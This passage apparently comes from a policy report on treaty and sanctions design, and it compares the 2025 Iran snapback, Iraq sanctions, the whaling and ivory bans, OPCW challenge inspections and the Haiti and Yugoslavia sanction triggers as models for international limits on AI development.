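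Supporters of the sanctions could at least get the subject discussed, because no state can veto a procedural vote, but winning such votes did not let them add a name to the sanctions list or appoint an investigator. On 12 March, Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on the committee's work and lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They lost by the same margin on 9 June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat provide temporary reports while the committee was not functioning.

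### The veto of the expert panel

The snapback also revived the legal basis for a panel of experts to investigate and report on violations. But Resolution 1929, which created the panel in 2010, gave it only a one-year mandate. The new mandate began when the sanctions returned and would end on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it.

The United States proposed a one-year renewal. On 17 September eleven members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The two negative votes were vetoes, so the renewal failed even though it had two more than the nine affirmative votes required.

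Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated that the snapback was illegal and said the panel therefore had no legal basis. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, accused Russia and China of trying to hide their prohibited dealings with Iran, according to the Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

The veto ended the mandate of a panel that had never started work. Appointing its members required consensus, and the Council had operated without them for the whole year, as Nichols (2026) explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Losing the mandate still matters because, even if Russia and China dropped their objections to the candidates, the Council would have to pass a new resolution before the experts could start.

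The reversed vote protected the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto, but it did not protect the bodies that monitor them, because disagreement in the Council affects the two differently.

| Part of the system | If the Council adopts no decision | Who can block it | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | They continue | Nobody alone; ending them takes nine votes and no veto | In force according to the UN Secretariat; Russia and China disagree |
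| The 1737 committee | It continues to exist, because it has no fixed term | Any of its fifteen members, by objecting to its decisions | No chair and no agreed decisions |
| Changes to the sanctions list | The list stays as it is | Any committee member | American update blocked in April |
| The expert panel | Its mandate ends | Any committee member for appointments; any permanent member for renewal | Mandate over; no members ever appointed |

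A rule that restores restrictions automatically is much weaker if its opponents can veto appointments of the staff who monitor compliance. Resolution 2231 could have given the monitors the same protection as the sanctions, for instance by keeping the panel in place for as long as the restored sanctions lasted and letting the Secretary-General appoint its members. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a similar problem when one member blocked appointments to a body that the WTO's own reversed vote relied on.

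After the vote, the American delegation said it would focus on getting a committee chair appointed and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Both steps still need Russian and Chinese consent.

Another option is to monitor the sanctions from outside the Council. After a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of countries set up its own monitoring team. By 1 October 2026 the United States was seeking a new multilateral body for Iran, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Such a team could publish evidence, but governments that reject the sanctions could dismiss its reports more easily than those of a panel with a Council mandate.

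### Which governments apply the sanctions

The Secretariat and most Council members consider the sanctions binding on all UN member states. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom reminded the General Assembly of this after the veto. It is much less clear how many states comply, because the committee and the panel would normally collect this information.

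The best-documented compliance is by governments that wanted the sanctions back. The EU quickly issued regulations for its members to apply them, according to Iran Watch (2025), a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. In June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and five European countries in urging every UN member to implement the sanctions fully, as Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reported. The appeal suggests that implementation was incomplete, though it does not show by how much.

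Russia and China say openly that the sanctions do not bind them, and the United States alleges that Russia has violated them. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, relays the accusation that Russia sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, which the restored arms embargo would forbid, and that it has repeatedly acquired Iranian ballistic missiles. These claims come from one party to the dispute, and checking them would have been the expert panel's job.

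Sedehi expects that many other governments could decline to apply the sanctions, citing the division in the Council, and would face no consequences while the committee is unable to act. The snapback therefore gave states willing to restrict Iran a legal basis for doing so, but put little new pressure on the rest.

Any economic effect of the UN sanctions is also hard to separate from the effect of American ones. The United States has had its own broad sanctions on Iran since 2018 and was still expanding them in September 2026, for example against digital currency networks. A bank or shipping company that avoids Iran may care far more about losing access to the American financial system than about a UN list. The war that began in February 2026 has also disrupted Iran's trade, so if Iran's economy weakened after September 2025, that alone would be weak evidence of the snapback's effect.

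### Iran's response and the loss of inspections

Iranian officials had warned that the return of sanctions could lead Iran to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which obliges it to accept inspections. More than a year later some inspections were still taking place, and in October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, still described access as Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran also treated the UN side of the deal as finished, and in December 2025 its ambassador told the Security Council that Resolution 2231 had lapsed and that the Secretary-General had no mandate to report on it, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

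The most serious loss of access came before the snapback. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025. The strikes came more than two months before the E3 gave notice, and restoring access was one of the E3's conditions for delaying the sanctions. The attacks therefore helped create the inspection dispute that the snapback was supposed to resolve.

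The snapback may have helped to end the Cairo agreement, which was an attempt to repair the damage. Iran declared the agreement terminated in November 2025, but only after the IAEA's board had passed a resolution critical of Iran, so the returned sanctions were not the only cause. The agreement might have failed even without the sanctions, since it had no timetable and, according to France, had not yet opened the most sensitive sites to inspectors.

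A second war made the effects still harder to separate. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities again. The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire in April, but exchanges of fire continued. The memorandum they signed in June left the nuclear questions for a later "final deal". Iran's anger over sanctions is only one of several possible reasons why inspectors cannot enter a site that has been bombed twice.

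Iran mainly blames the attacks. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the order of events partly supports it. Western governments answer that the attacks do not cancel Iran's duty to let inspectors in.

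In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors in Iran visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, but it has been unable to verify the amount or location since June 2025. Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence whether the country slowed, stopped or hid its most sensitive nuclear work after the sanctions returned.

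In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief by FDD, an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran. The Council's sanctions committee was already paralysed, and Russia or China could veto any new penalties. On 19 November the United States and the E3 again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran had not agreed by then, almost fourteen months after the sanctions returned.

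## Restrictions that proved hard to lift

The Iran snapback reversed the Security Council's ordinary rule, under which sanctions without an end date continue until nine members vote to end them and no permanent member objects. The Council applied the ordinary rule to its sanctions on Iraq from 1990 to 2003. States also banned commercial whaling and the ivory trade by large majorities and later disagreed about relaxing the bans. All three restrictions were hard to lift because they stayed in force whenever the voters failed to agree, even though lifting them required no more votes than imposing them.

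| | Iraq sanctions | Whaling ban | Ivory ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to impose | 9 of 15, with no veto | Three quarters of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast |
| Votes to lift | The same | The same | The same |
| If no decision passes | Sanctions continue | Ban continues | Ban continues |
| Who can keep it in force | One permanent member, or any seven members | Just over a quarter of those voting | Just over a third of those voting |
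| Legal way out for a state that loses the vote | None | Objection, research permits or withdrawal | Reservation or withdrawal |

### Iraq and the dispute over what would end the sanctions

The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Thirteen members voted for it, while Cuba and Yemen abstained. The embargo was originally meant to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. By the time they left, in February 1991, the Council also wanted Iraq to disarm and pay compensation. The Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the ceasefire that April, kept the embargo and gave new conditions for ending it.

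The bans on Iraq's exports and imports had separate conditions. Under paragraph 22, the ban on exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Disarmament meant giving up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days in light of the "policies and practices of the Government of Iraq", including how far it had carried out all relevant resolutions.

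The second test could cover almost anything the Iraqi government did. According to MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, some Council members thought the relevant resolutions included Resolution 688, which concerned Iraq's treatment of its own population and set no precise criteria for compliance. MERIP concluded that this ambiguity gave each permanent member a reverse veto in the older sense of the term, which is the power to keep a measure in place by blocking its repeal.

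Even the more specific test in paragraph 22 depended on the Council's agreement, so no inspector's finding could end the oil ban by itself. France and Russia thought the Council should lift the ban once Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that compliance on weapons would be enough. This weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate, since it could disarm completely and still be unable to sell its oil freely.

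Regular reviews did not solve the problem, because a review that ended in disagreement left the sanctions in place. The UN Security Council understood this. Six days after Resolution 687, it approved an observer mission on the Iraq–Kuwait border, and *Resolution 689 (1991)* noted that only a further Council decision could end the mission, which the Council would review every six months.

### Exemptions, and then evasion

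Governments could agree on exemptions from the embargo on Iraq even when they could not agree to lift it. Resolution 687 exempted medicine and let states sell food to Iraq after notifying the Council's sanctions committee. Other civilian supplies needed the committee's approval under a "no-objection" procedure, which let any of its fifteen members block a shipment.

In August 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil to pay for essential supplies, under close UN monitoring. Iraq refused. A second offer in 1995 led to the oil-for-food programme, under which exports began in December 1996. The Council raised the ceiling on sales in 1998 and removed it in 1999, but the UN still controlled the money and the embargo formally remained in force.

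These exemptions had the same voting threshold as lifting the embargo, so the United States could have vetoed them. It had a reason not to, because relieving some of the harm to civilians made the remaining sanctions easier to defend. The United States and Britain also kept the power to hold up individual contracts in the committee, and by 2002 more than $5 billion worth were on hold. That May the Council reversed the default for civilian goods, so contracts could go ahead unless they included items on a special review list.

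The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* counts 39 Council resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002. The Council was clearly able to act on Iraq, but it did not agree to end the embargo in those years. It came closest in December 1999, when it said it intended to suspend most civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. The suspension would end on the fifth working day after inspectors reported non-cooperation, unless the Council decided otherwise. This was an early form of snapback, triggered by the inspectors' report instead of by an individual state. Iraq rejected the plan, so the Council never tested it.

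Meanwhile, compliance declined. Jordan had bought Iraqi oil throughout the 1990s, and the sanctions committee tolerated it. In the autumn of 2000, several governments allowed flights to Baghdad without the committee's approval, and Syria began importing oil through a reopened pipeline. The embargo loosened without a vote, and much of the loosening came from Iraq's neighbours, which had the most to gain from trade.

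The embargo ended in May 2003, two months after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. Those two governments and Spain proposed the resolution that ended it.

Defenders of the sanctions, such as the scholars George Lopez and David Cortright, argue that the policy kept Iraq contained. American-led teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. UN control of Iraq's oil money and imports probably made rearmament much harder. On this view, the veto prevented France and Russia from ending a policy that was working.

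The effect of the sanctions on Iraq is hard to isolate because UN inspections, an arms embargo and the threat of force were also in place for much of this period. Iraq destroyed most of its prohibited weapons in 1991 but could not convince other governments that it had. The sanctions may therefore have helped prevent a new programme while also outlasting the weapons they were meant to eliminate. A narrower ban on arms and weapons-related goods might have contained Iraq nearly as well, with much less harm to civilians.

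### Caron's criticism and the move to end dates

David Caron criticised this kind of veto in his 1993 article *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. As Galbraith explains, Caron concluded that a resolution does not lapse automatically when circumstances change, so a measure can stay in force after the agreement behind it no longer exists.

Caron's main concern was legitimacy. Sanctions that began as a joint decision can end up staying in force only because one government refuses to end them, which gives other governments less reason to apply them. The usual argument for the veto, that it stops the UN from acting against a great power, is also weaker here because ending sanctions on a third country would rarely threaten a great power.

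Under Caron's remedy, a supermajority could end a resolution over a permanent member's objection. The drawback is that a permanent member may refuse to impose sanctions if it cannot control when they end. So an easier exit, which Galbraith saw as a reason to vote for a resolution, can also be a reason to vote against one. In 1991, an easier exit would have made the Iraq resolution more attractive to France and less attractive to the United States.

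From 2000 the Council chose a simpler solution and usually gave new sanctions an end date. Lutz Oette's 2002 article *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq: Never Again!* describes this change. Galbraith's example is the Liberia resolution of March 2001, which limited certain sanctions to one year and made any extension depend partly on whether Liberia had complied.

An end date stops a permanent member from prolonging sanctions by vetoing their removal, but it also lets a single permanent member end them by vetoing their renewal. A veto ended the North Korea expert panel's mandate in this way. Sanctions with end dates can still last. The Council renewed the Liberian measures many times and ended them in stages, removing the last in 2016.

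### How nine votes could keep a whaling ban that needed twenty-four

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits by amending the Schedule, which is part of its founding treaty. Under Article III of that treaty, the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but amendments to catch limits need three quarters, whether they raise or lower the limit.

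In 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The ban needed three quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, so it passed with one vote to spare. Lifting it required the same majority, so nine of those 32 countries could have kept it in place. If the ban had anywhere from nine to 23 supporters, whichever policy was already in place would stand. The fifteen-state council has a smaller version of this range, in which previous decisions persist.

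When the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero, it promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. The limits stayed at zero after 1990 because the Commission had promised only to consider a change, and making one still required a three-quarters majority. In 1994 the Commission accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches but did not put it into use, because members could not agree on inspection and other accompanying rules.

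Whaling countries objected that a permanent ban did not fit the treaty. Its preamble describes the aim as conserving whale stocks to allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry", and Article V requires amendments to rest on scientific findings and take account of the industry's interests. Their opponents replied that the treaty also allows full protection of species, and many of them no longer accepted commercial whaling at all. As with Iraq, states that had voted for the same restriction disagreed about its purpose.

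#### Objections, permits and withdrawal

The whaling treaty gives a government that loses a vote several ways to avoid the result. Under Article V, it has ninety days to object to an amendment, and an objection gives other governments more time to object. The amendment then binds only the governments that have not objected. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban on commercial whaling. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened to cut its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland, which had not objected, left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban.

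Japan then relied on research permits. Article VIII allows each government to authorise its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research and to set the number. It also requires the whales to be processed as far as practicable, so the meat from Japan's programme went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research under the treaty. Japan paused for one season and returned with a smaller programme.

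The separate exemption for Indigenous subsistence whaling shows that exemptions with expiry dates can become bargaining chips. The Commission had to renew the subsistence quotas every few years, also by a three-quarters vote. In May 2002 Japan and its allies blocked renewal of the quota for bowhead whales, which communities in Alaska and eastern Russia hunt. The Commission approved it at a special meeting five months later. The three-quarters rule, which had let opponents of whaling keep the commercial ban, also let supporters of whaling block an exemption that most members wanted.

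Both sides also tried to gain votes by recruiting new members. Any government can join the treaty by giving written notice, whether or not it has a coast, and each member has one vote. Thirty-seven countries took part in the 1982 vote, and the Commission had 89 members by 2018. In 2006 this recruitment gave the pro-whaling side a 33 to 32 majority for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, since lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

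In its last major attempt, in September 2018, Japan proposed allowing catches from abundant stocks and letting some future amendments pass by simple majority. The proposal lost by 27 votes to 41. It needed 51 of the 68 votes under the three-quarters rule, but it would also have failed under a simple majority.

Japan gave notice in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. Under Article XI of the whaling convention, notice by 1 January takes effect on 30 June of the same year, and other members have a month to follow. Norway and Iceland stayed. Japan resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, but only in its own waters. Its departure weakened the Commission's authority over a major whaling country, but it also ended Japan's Antarctic hunt, which opponents had spent years trying to stop.

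### Ivory sales and a committee that could halt them

The ivory ban is a closer match for the design proposed for AI limits, because the states that relaxed it tried to make the relaxation easy to stop. In 1989 the parties to the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) moved the African elephant to Appendix I, which prohibits commercial international trade. The vote was 76 to 11, with four abstentions, and the required two-thirds majority was 58. Several countries involved in the trade entered reservations, which exempted them from the listing.

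*The African elephant* (Sharp, 1997) describes how three southern African countries that had opposed the ban prepared to challenge it again. In June 1997 they won the two-thirds majority they needed. The parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II, which permits controlled trade, and allowed one experimental sale of existing ivory stocks to Japan.

CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) lists nine conditions for the relaxation. The sellers had to correct weaknesses in their controls, put the revenue into elephant conservation and withdraw their reservations, which meant giving up their existing exemption from the ban to get a limited right to trade. The Standing Committee, a small group of regional representatives that acts between full conferences, had to agree that all the conditions were met. It also had to adopt a mechanism to halt trade and return the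 elephants to Appendix I immediately if a country broke the conditions or the sale increased poaching or smuggling.

#### How the power to halt trade became weaker

This only looked like an unequal threshold, because although relaxing the ban took two thirds of all the parties, a small committee could not formally restore it. The committee could only recommend that the trading countries stop. When it met in March 1998, the United States argued that only the parties themselves could move a species between appendices. According to CITES's *SC40 Summary Report* (1998), a European Commission official who had helped to draft the decision said nobody had intended the committee to do so.

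The committee normally worked by consensus, and its chairman could not remember it ever holding a vote. Two days later it held one, on whether to meet in private. Ten members voted and split five to five, so Switzerland, which could vote only to break ties, decided the matter. A simple majority could presumably have recommended a halt in the same way. The voters included Namibia, which wanted to sell ivory, and Japan, the only country allowed to buy it.

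CITES's *Operational Procedure Regarding Implementation of Paragraph g) of Decision 10.1, Part A* (1999) added another step, in which the Secretariat would recommend a halt if a country broke the conditions or if the Secretariat found an "important increase" in poaching or smuggling "owing to" the sale. The second test would have been very hard to meet. Israel's observer had complained that nobody had defined an escalation. TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, had warned that the reporting system available in 1998 could not establish trends or their causes.

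Timing was an even bigger problem. The European Commission's observer pointed out that the committee could not stop the trade if it evaluated poaching only after the trade had taken place. In February 1999 the committee authorised Namibia to sell 13.8 tonnes and Zimbabwe 20 tonnes, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. It delayed Botswana's approval because the Secretariat had found serious gaps in the country's records, but Botswana soon satisfied the committee and joined the sale that spring. The committee appears never to have used its power to halt trade.

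The committee's power to withhold approval mattered much more. In 2002 the parties agreed in principle to a second sale of ivory, by Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. Kenya and eight other African countries told the committee that the sellers had not met the conditions, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations. Scoop's *UN-Backed Treaty Suspends Ivory Exports Due To Deficient Monitoring Of Poaching* (2006) reported that in October 2006 the committee blocked the export of 60 tonnes of ivory because a new system for monitoring poaching did not yet have adequate baseline data. If the sale had already taken place, the same lack of evidence would have been a reason for the committee not to act.

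A compromise in 2007 allowed a larger sale, which included Zimbabwe, in return for a nine-year pause in proposals for further sales from the four countries. The parties also planned a procedure for deciding on future trade, but never adopted one. According to CITES, the preparatory work was to consider the effect of legal sales on poaching and the initial impact of the sale just agreed. China and Japan bought about 100 tonnes of ivory in 2008, and there has been no authorised sale of that kind since.

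The best-known study of the 2008 sale is *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, a 2016 paper by Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar. They found that illegal ivory production rose abruptly, by about 66%, when CITES announced the sale. They suggest that legal ivory increased demand and made it easier to pass off illegal ivory as legal. *Elephant proposals and working documents*, a campaign group's briefing, cites the paper as evidence against further trade.

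This is inconclusive evidence against the claim that a limited legal supply would undercut poachers. The sale affected the whole market at once, so there was no unaffected group of elephants for comparison. Chinese demand was also growing, and other researchers have disputed how much of the increase the sale caused. If experts still disagree years later, a committee could hardly have established the cause in time to stop the shipments.

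### What states did when they could not lift a restriction

In all three cases, governments that could not end a restriction looked for ways to weaken or escape it. They negotiated exemptions for Iraqi oil, issued research permits for whaling and arranged one-off ivory sales. Syria traded with Iraq in breach of the embargo, and Norway used a legal objection to continue whaling. Japan and Iceland left the whaling treaty, but Iceland later rejoined.

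Not all of these governments were part of a majority blocked by a minority. Japan was in the minority in 2018, and the southern African countries won their vote in 1997. The 2006 whaling vote is the clearest example of a blocked majority, but the margin was a single vote.

The right to opt out may also have helped the whaling ban survive. Norway could reject the ban without leaving the Commission, and the ban has bound most other members for four decades. Iraq's trading partners had no such option, so those that wanted to trade had to break the rules or persuade the Council to change them. But the whaling ban could survive objections partly because only a few countries wanted to hunt whales. If every major whaling country had objected in 1982 and kept its objection, the ban would have achieved very little.

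These three cases were chosen because the restrictions were hard to lift, so they cannot show how often that happens. The Council's arms embargo on South Africa also had no end date, yet the Council lifted it unanimously in 1994, after the country's first democratic election. The voting rule was the same as for the Iraq sanctions, but the permanent members agreed that the embargo had achieved its purpose. The three cases also cannot show the effect of requiring more votes to lift a restriction than to impose it, since none of them had that rule. Whaling and ivory were also small industries by the time states banned them, so governments gave up much less than they would by limiting a technology central to their economies and armed forces.

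## Triggers and reversed votes in other international bodies

Other international bodies have let one state or official start a restriction, or a step towards enforcing one, unless others vote to stop it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) routinely used such a rule from 1995 until the United States disabled part of the system. No government has used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a surprise inspection. The table also includes the sanctions on Haiti, which took an ordinary vote to reimpose.

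| Rule | Who can start the step | What it takes to stop it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | 31 of 41 votes within 12 hours | Never |
| Return of Haiti sanctions, 1993 | The UN Secretary-General, by a report that leads to a vote | One veto, or seven of the Security Council's 15 members not voting in favour | Once |
| Return of Yugoslavia sanctions, 1995–96 | Either of two officials in Bosnia | Nine votes and no veto, within five days | Never |
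| Adoption of WTO rulings | The state that wants the ruling adopted | A decision to reject it, with no member objecting | Routine until December 2019 |

### Inspections that nobody has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects sites that members have declared. Under Article IX of the convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Preparations begin once the OPCW's Director-General has checked that the request is complete. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

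The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 council members, or at least 31 votes.

Neither the state that requests the inspection nor the state it accuses may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, but blocking the inspection still takes 31 votes, so nine members can prevent a block. Abstaining or failing to get instructions from home in time has the same effect as voting for the inspection. The Western group holds ten council seats, so if one of its members accused a council member from another group, the other nine could prevent a block. If neither state is on the council, it takes eleven members to do so.

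An inspection team can enter the country more easily than it can reach the evidence. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the site, and it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Together with the 12 hours' notice, this delay could give the state five days to move or destroy evidence.

This makes a request risky for the government that makes it. It has to set out the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal intelligence sources, and the inspectors may find nothing. The accused state could then demand an inspection of its own in return. If the Executive Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can also consider making the requesting state pay some of the costs. (MIRI's November agreement would avoid the need for an accusation at supervised training runs by having American and Chinese inspectors there anyway.)

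Governments also have less confrontational options. They can ask another member directly for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or go through the Executive Council, which can call on a group of experts. If they have no satisfactory answer after 60 days, they can request a special session of all the members. None of these steps is required before a challenge inspection, but a government unsure of its evidence has good reason to try them first.

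Syria was the most obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a research institute on arms and conflict, OPCW investigations later showed that Syria had broken the rules and used chemical weapons several times from 2014. The attack on Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). Even then, no member demanded an inspection. The OPCW had already created special teams to investigate attacks in Syria and check its declaration, so a challenge inspection might have caused a confrontation and added little else.

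Supporters of challenge inspections can argue that the threat of one deters cheating even if no inspection ever takes place. The OPCW's members evidently want to keep the option, since their review conferences in 2003 and 2008 asked the agency to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). Deterrence is hard to rule out because a government that decided not to build a secret plant would leave no trace of that decision.

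But the threat did not deter Syria. After a new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025, inspectors visited 20 locations and concluded that Syria might have been required to declare at least two of them, according to OPCW (2026). The old government was fighting a civil war with Russian support, so a state with more to lose might respond differently. Still, the threat probably became less credible each time members had strong suspicions and did not act on them.

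### How Haiti's sanctions came back in a week

In June 1993 the UN Security Council imposed an oil and arms embargo on Haiti, where the army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The army's commander, Raoul Cédras, then signed the Governors Island Agreement, which provided for Aristide's return by 30 October. On 27 August the Council suspended the embargo by fifteen votes to none.

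The UN Security Council's *Resolution 861 (1993)* suspended sanctions on Haiti without a snapback. The Council only confirmed "its readiness" to end the suspension if the Secretary-General, after considering the views of the Secretary General of the Organization of American States (OAS), reported that the Haitian authorities had not complied in good faith. Even after such a report, the sanctions would return only if the Council voted to reimpose them, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

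Three weeks later, after at least a dozen killings in Haiti, the Council made a firmer promise. In its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1993), it said it would immediately restore the appropriate sanctions if the Secretary-General found "serious and consistent non-compliance". This was still a political commitment, but it set a standard, made the Secretary-General the judge of the facts and made it embarrassing for members to do nothing.

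On 11 October armed civilians and a lack of dock workers prevented a ship carrying part of a UN mission from landing at Port-au-Prince. That evening the UN Security Council met for five minutes and asked the Secretary-General whether this amounted to non-compliance by the army. Two days later he reported that it did, and the Council voted unanimously to restore the sanctions, 47 days after they were suspended. That meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1993).

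The new resolution gave the army until the end of 18 October. The embargo would then return without another vote unless the Secretary-General reported that the authorities were fully carrying out the agreement and had made it possible for the UN mission to work. Once the Council had voted, only he could stop the sanctions from returning.

The Council restored sanctions quickly mainly because no permanent member wanted to protect Cédras. The breach was also public and easy to establish, and it had stopped a mission the Council had sent. The Secretary-General's finding meant that no government had to make the accusation alone. The Spanish representative recalled his delegation's statement in August that the Council should be ready to restore sanctions as quickly as it had lifted them.

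Sanctions on Haiti returned a week after the incident at the port, while the Iran snapback took effect thirty days after the European notice. An ordinary vote can therefore be faster than an automatic procedure when the permanent members agree.

The Council needed another vote to enforce the embargo. On 16 October 1993 it unanimously authorised states to stop and inspect ships bound for Haiti, according to UN Security Council (1993). In May 1994 the Secretary-General told the Council that the army's attitude had not changed, according to United Nations (1994). Restoring the sanctions had been easy, but they were not enough to bring back the government. Aristide returned in October 1994, after the United States had threatened to invade and landed troops.

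### A trigger held by two officials in Bosnia

Two years after the Haiti vote, the Security Council adopted a much stronger rule for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro. On 22 November 1995, the day after negotiators in Dayton, Ohio, initialled a peace agreement for Bosnia, the Council unanimously suspended its economic sanctions.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1022 (1995)* allowed either of two officials to trigger the return of sanctions: the High Representative, who oversaw the civilian side of the peace agreement, or the commander of the international military force. If either reported that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly to meet their obligations", the sanctions would return on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless it decided otherwise.

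Stopping the sanctions from returning would have taken nine votes and no veto. Any permanent member therefore had a reverse veto, twenty years before the Iran deal. It could block an attempt to stop the sanctions' return, although it could not start the process itself. The Council had tried a similar idea in September 1994. As Galbraith notes, it made some sanctions relief depend on a certificate from two international mediators, and certain findings by the Secretary-General could end that relief within five days.

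A separate resolution adopted on the same day used the opposite default for the arms embargo on all the former Yugoslav states. The embargo would end in stages, and the last restrictions would lapse after 180 days, once the Secretary-General had submitted a report, unless the Council decided otherwise. Russia abstained, and its representative said that lifting the embargo ran counter to the spirit of the Council's debate, which had emphasised peace and stability, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides on Phased Lifting of Arms Embargo Against Former Yugoslavia* (1995). Russia supported the resolution suspending the economic sanctions and called it balanced, noting that it allowed for their return.

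Neither official ever used the trigger, although Yugoslavia and the Bosnian Serbs were breaking important parts of the agreement. ICTY (1996), a report by the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found that the Bosnian Serb authorities had carried out none of the scores of arrest warrants the tribunal had sent them. Yugoslavia had let Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general whom the tribunal had indicted for genocide, appear openly in Belgrade.

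Some of the people who most wanted the sanctions back had no power to trigger them. The tribunal's president, Antonio Cassese, said he would ask for sanctions on the Bosnian Serbs, according to The Irish Times' *Tribunal head wants sanctions*. Bosnia's ambassador to the UN also urged the Council by letter to reimpose them (Sacirbey, 1996). The Council could have reimposed them by an ordinary vote, but only if no permanent member vetoed it.

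The threat had some effect. On 12 June 1996 the High Representative, Carl Bildt, warned the Bosnian Serbs that the sanctions would return if they kept ignoring the agreement, according to Serbian Digest. The governments overseeing the peace process repeated the warning that week in the Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Florence Conclusions* (1996). Bildt was trying to remove Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, whom the tribunal had indicted for genocide. Under this pressure, Karadžić signed a document transferring his duties to a deputy.

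The concession still let Karadžić call himself president and lead his party without breaking the terms that Bildt's office had drafted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bildt Got What He Asked for From Karadzic but Not What He Expected*. An American envoy, Richard Holbrooke, obtained a stronger commitment on 18 July. Karadžić agreed to give up the presidency and his remaining powers, according to OHR (1996), a bulletin from the High Representative's office. He did not face trial until after his arrest in 2008.

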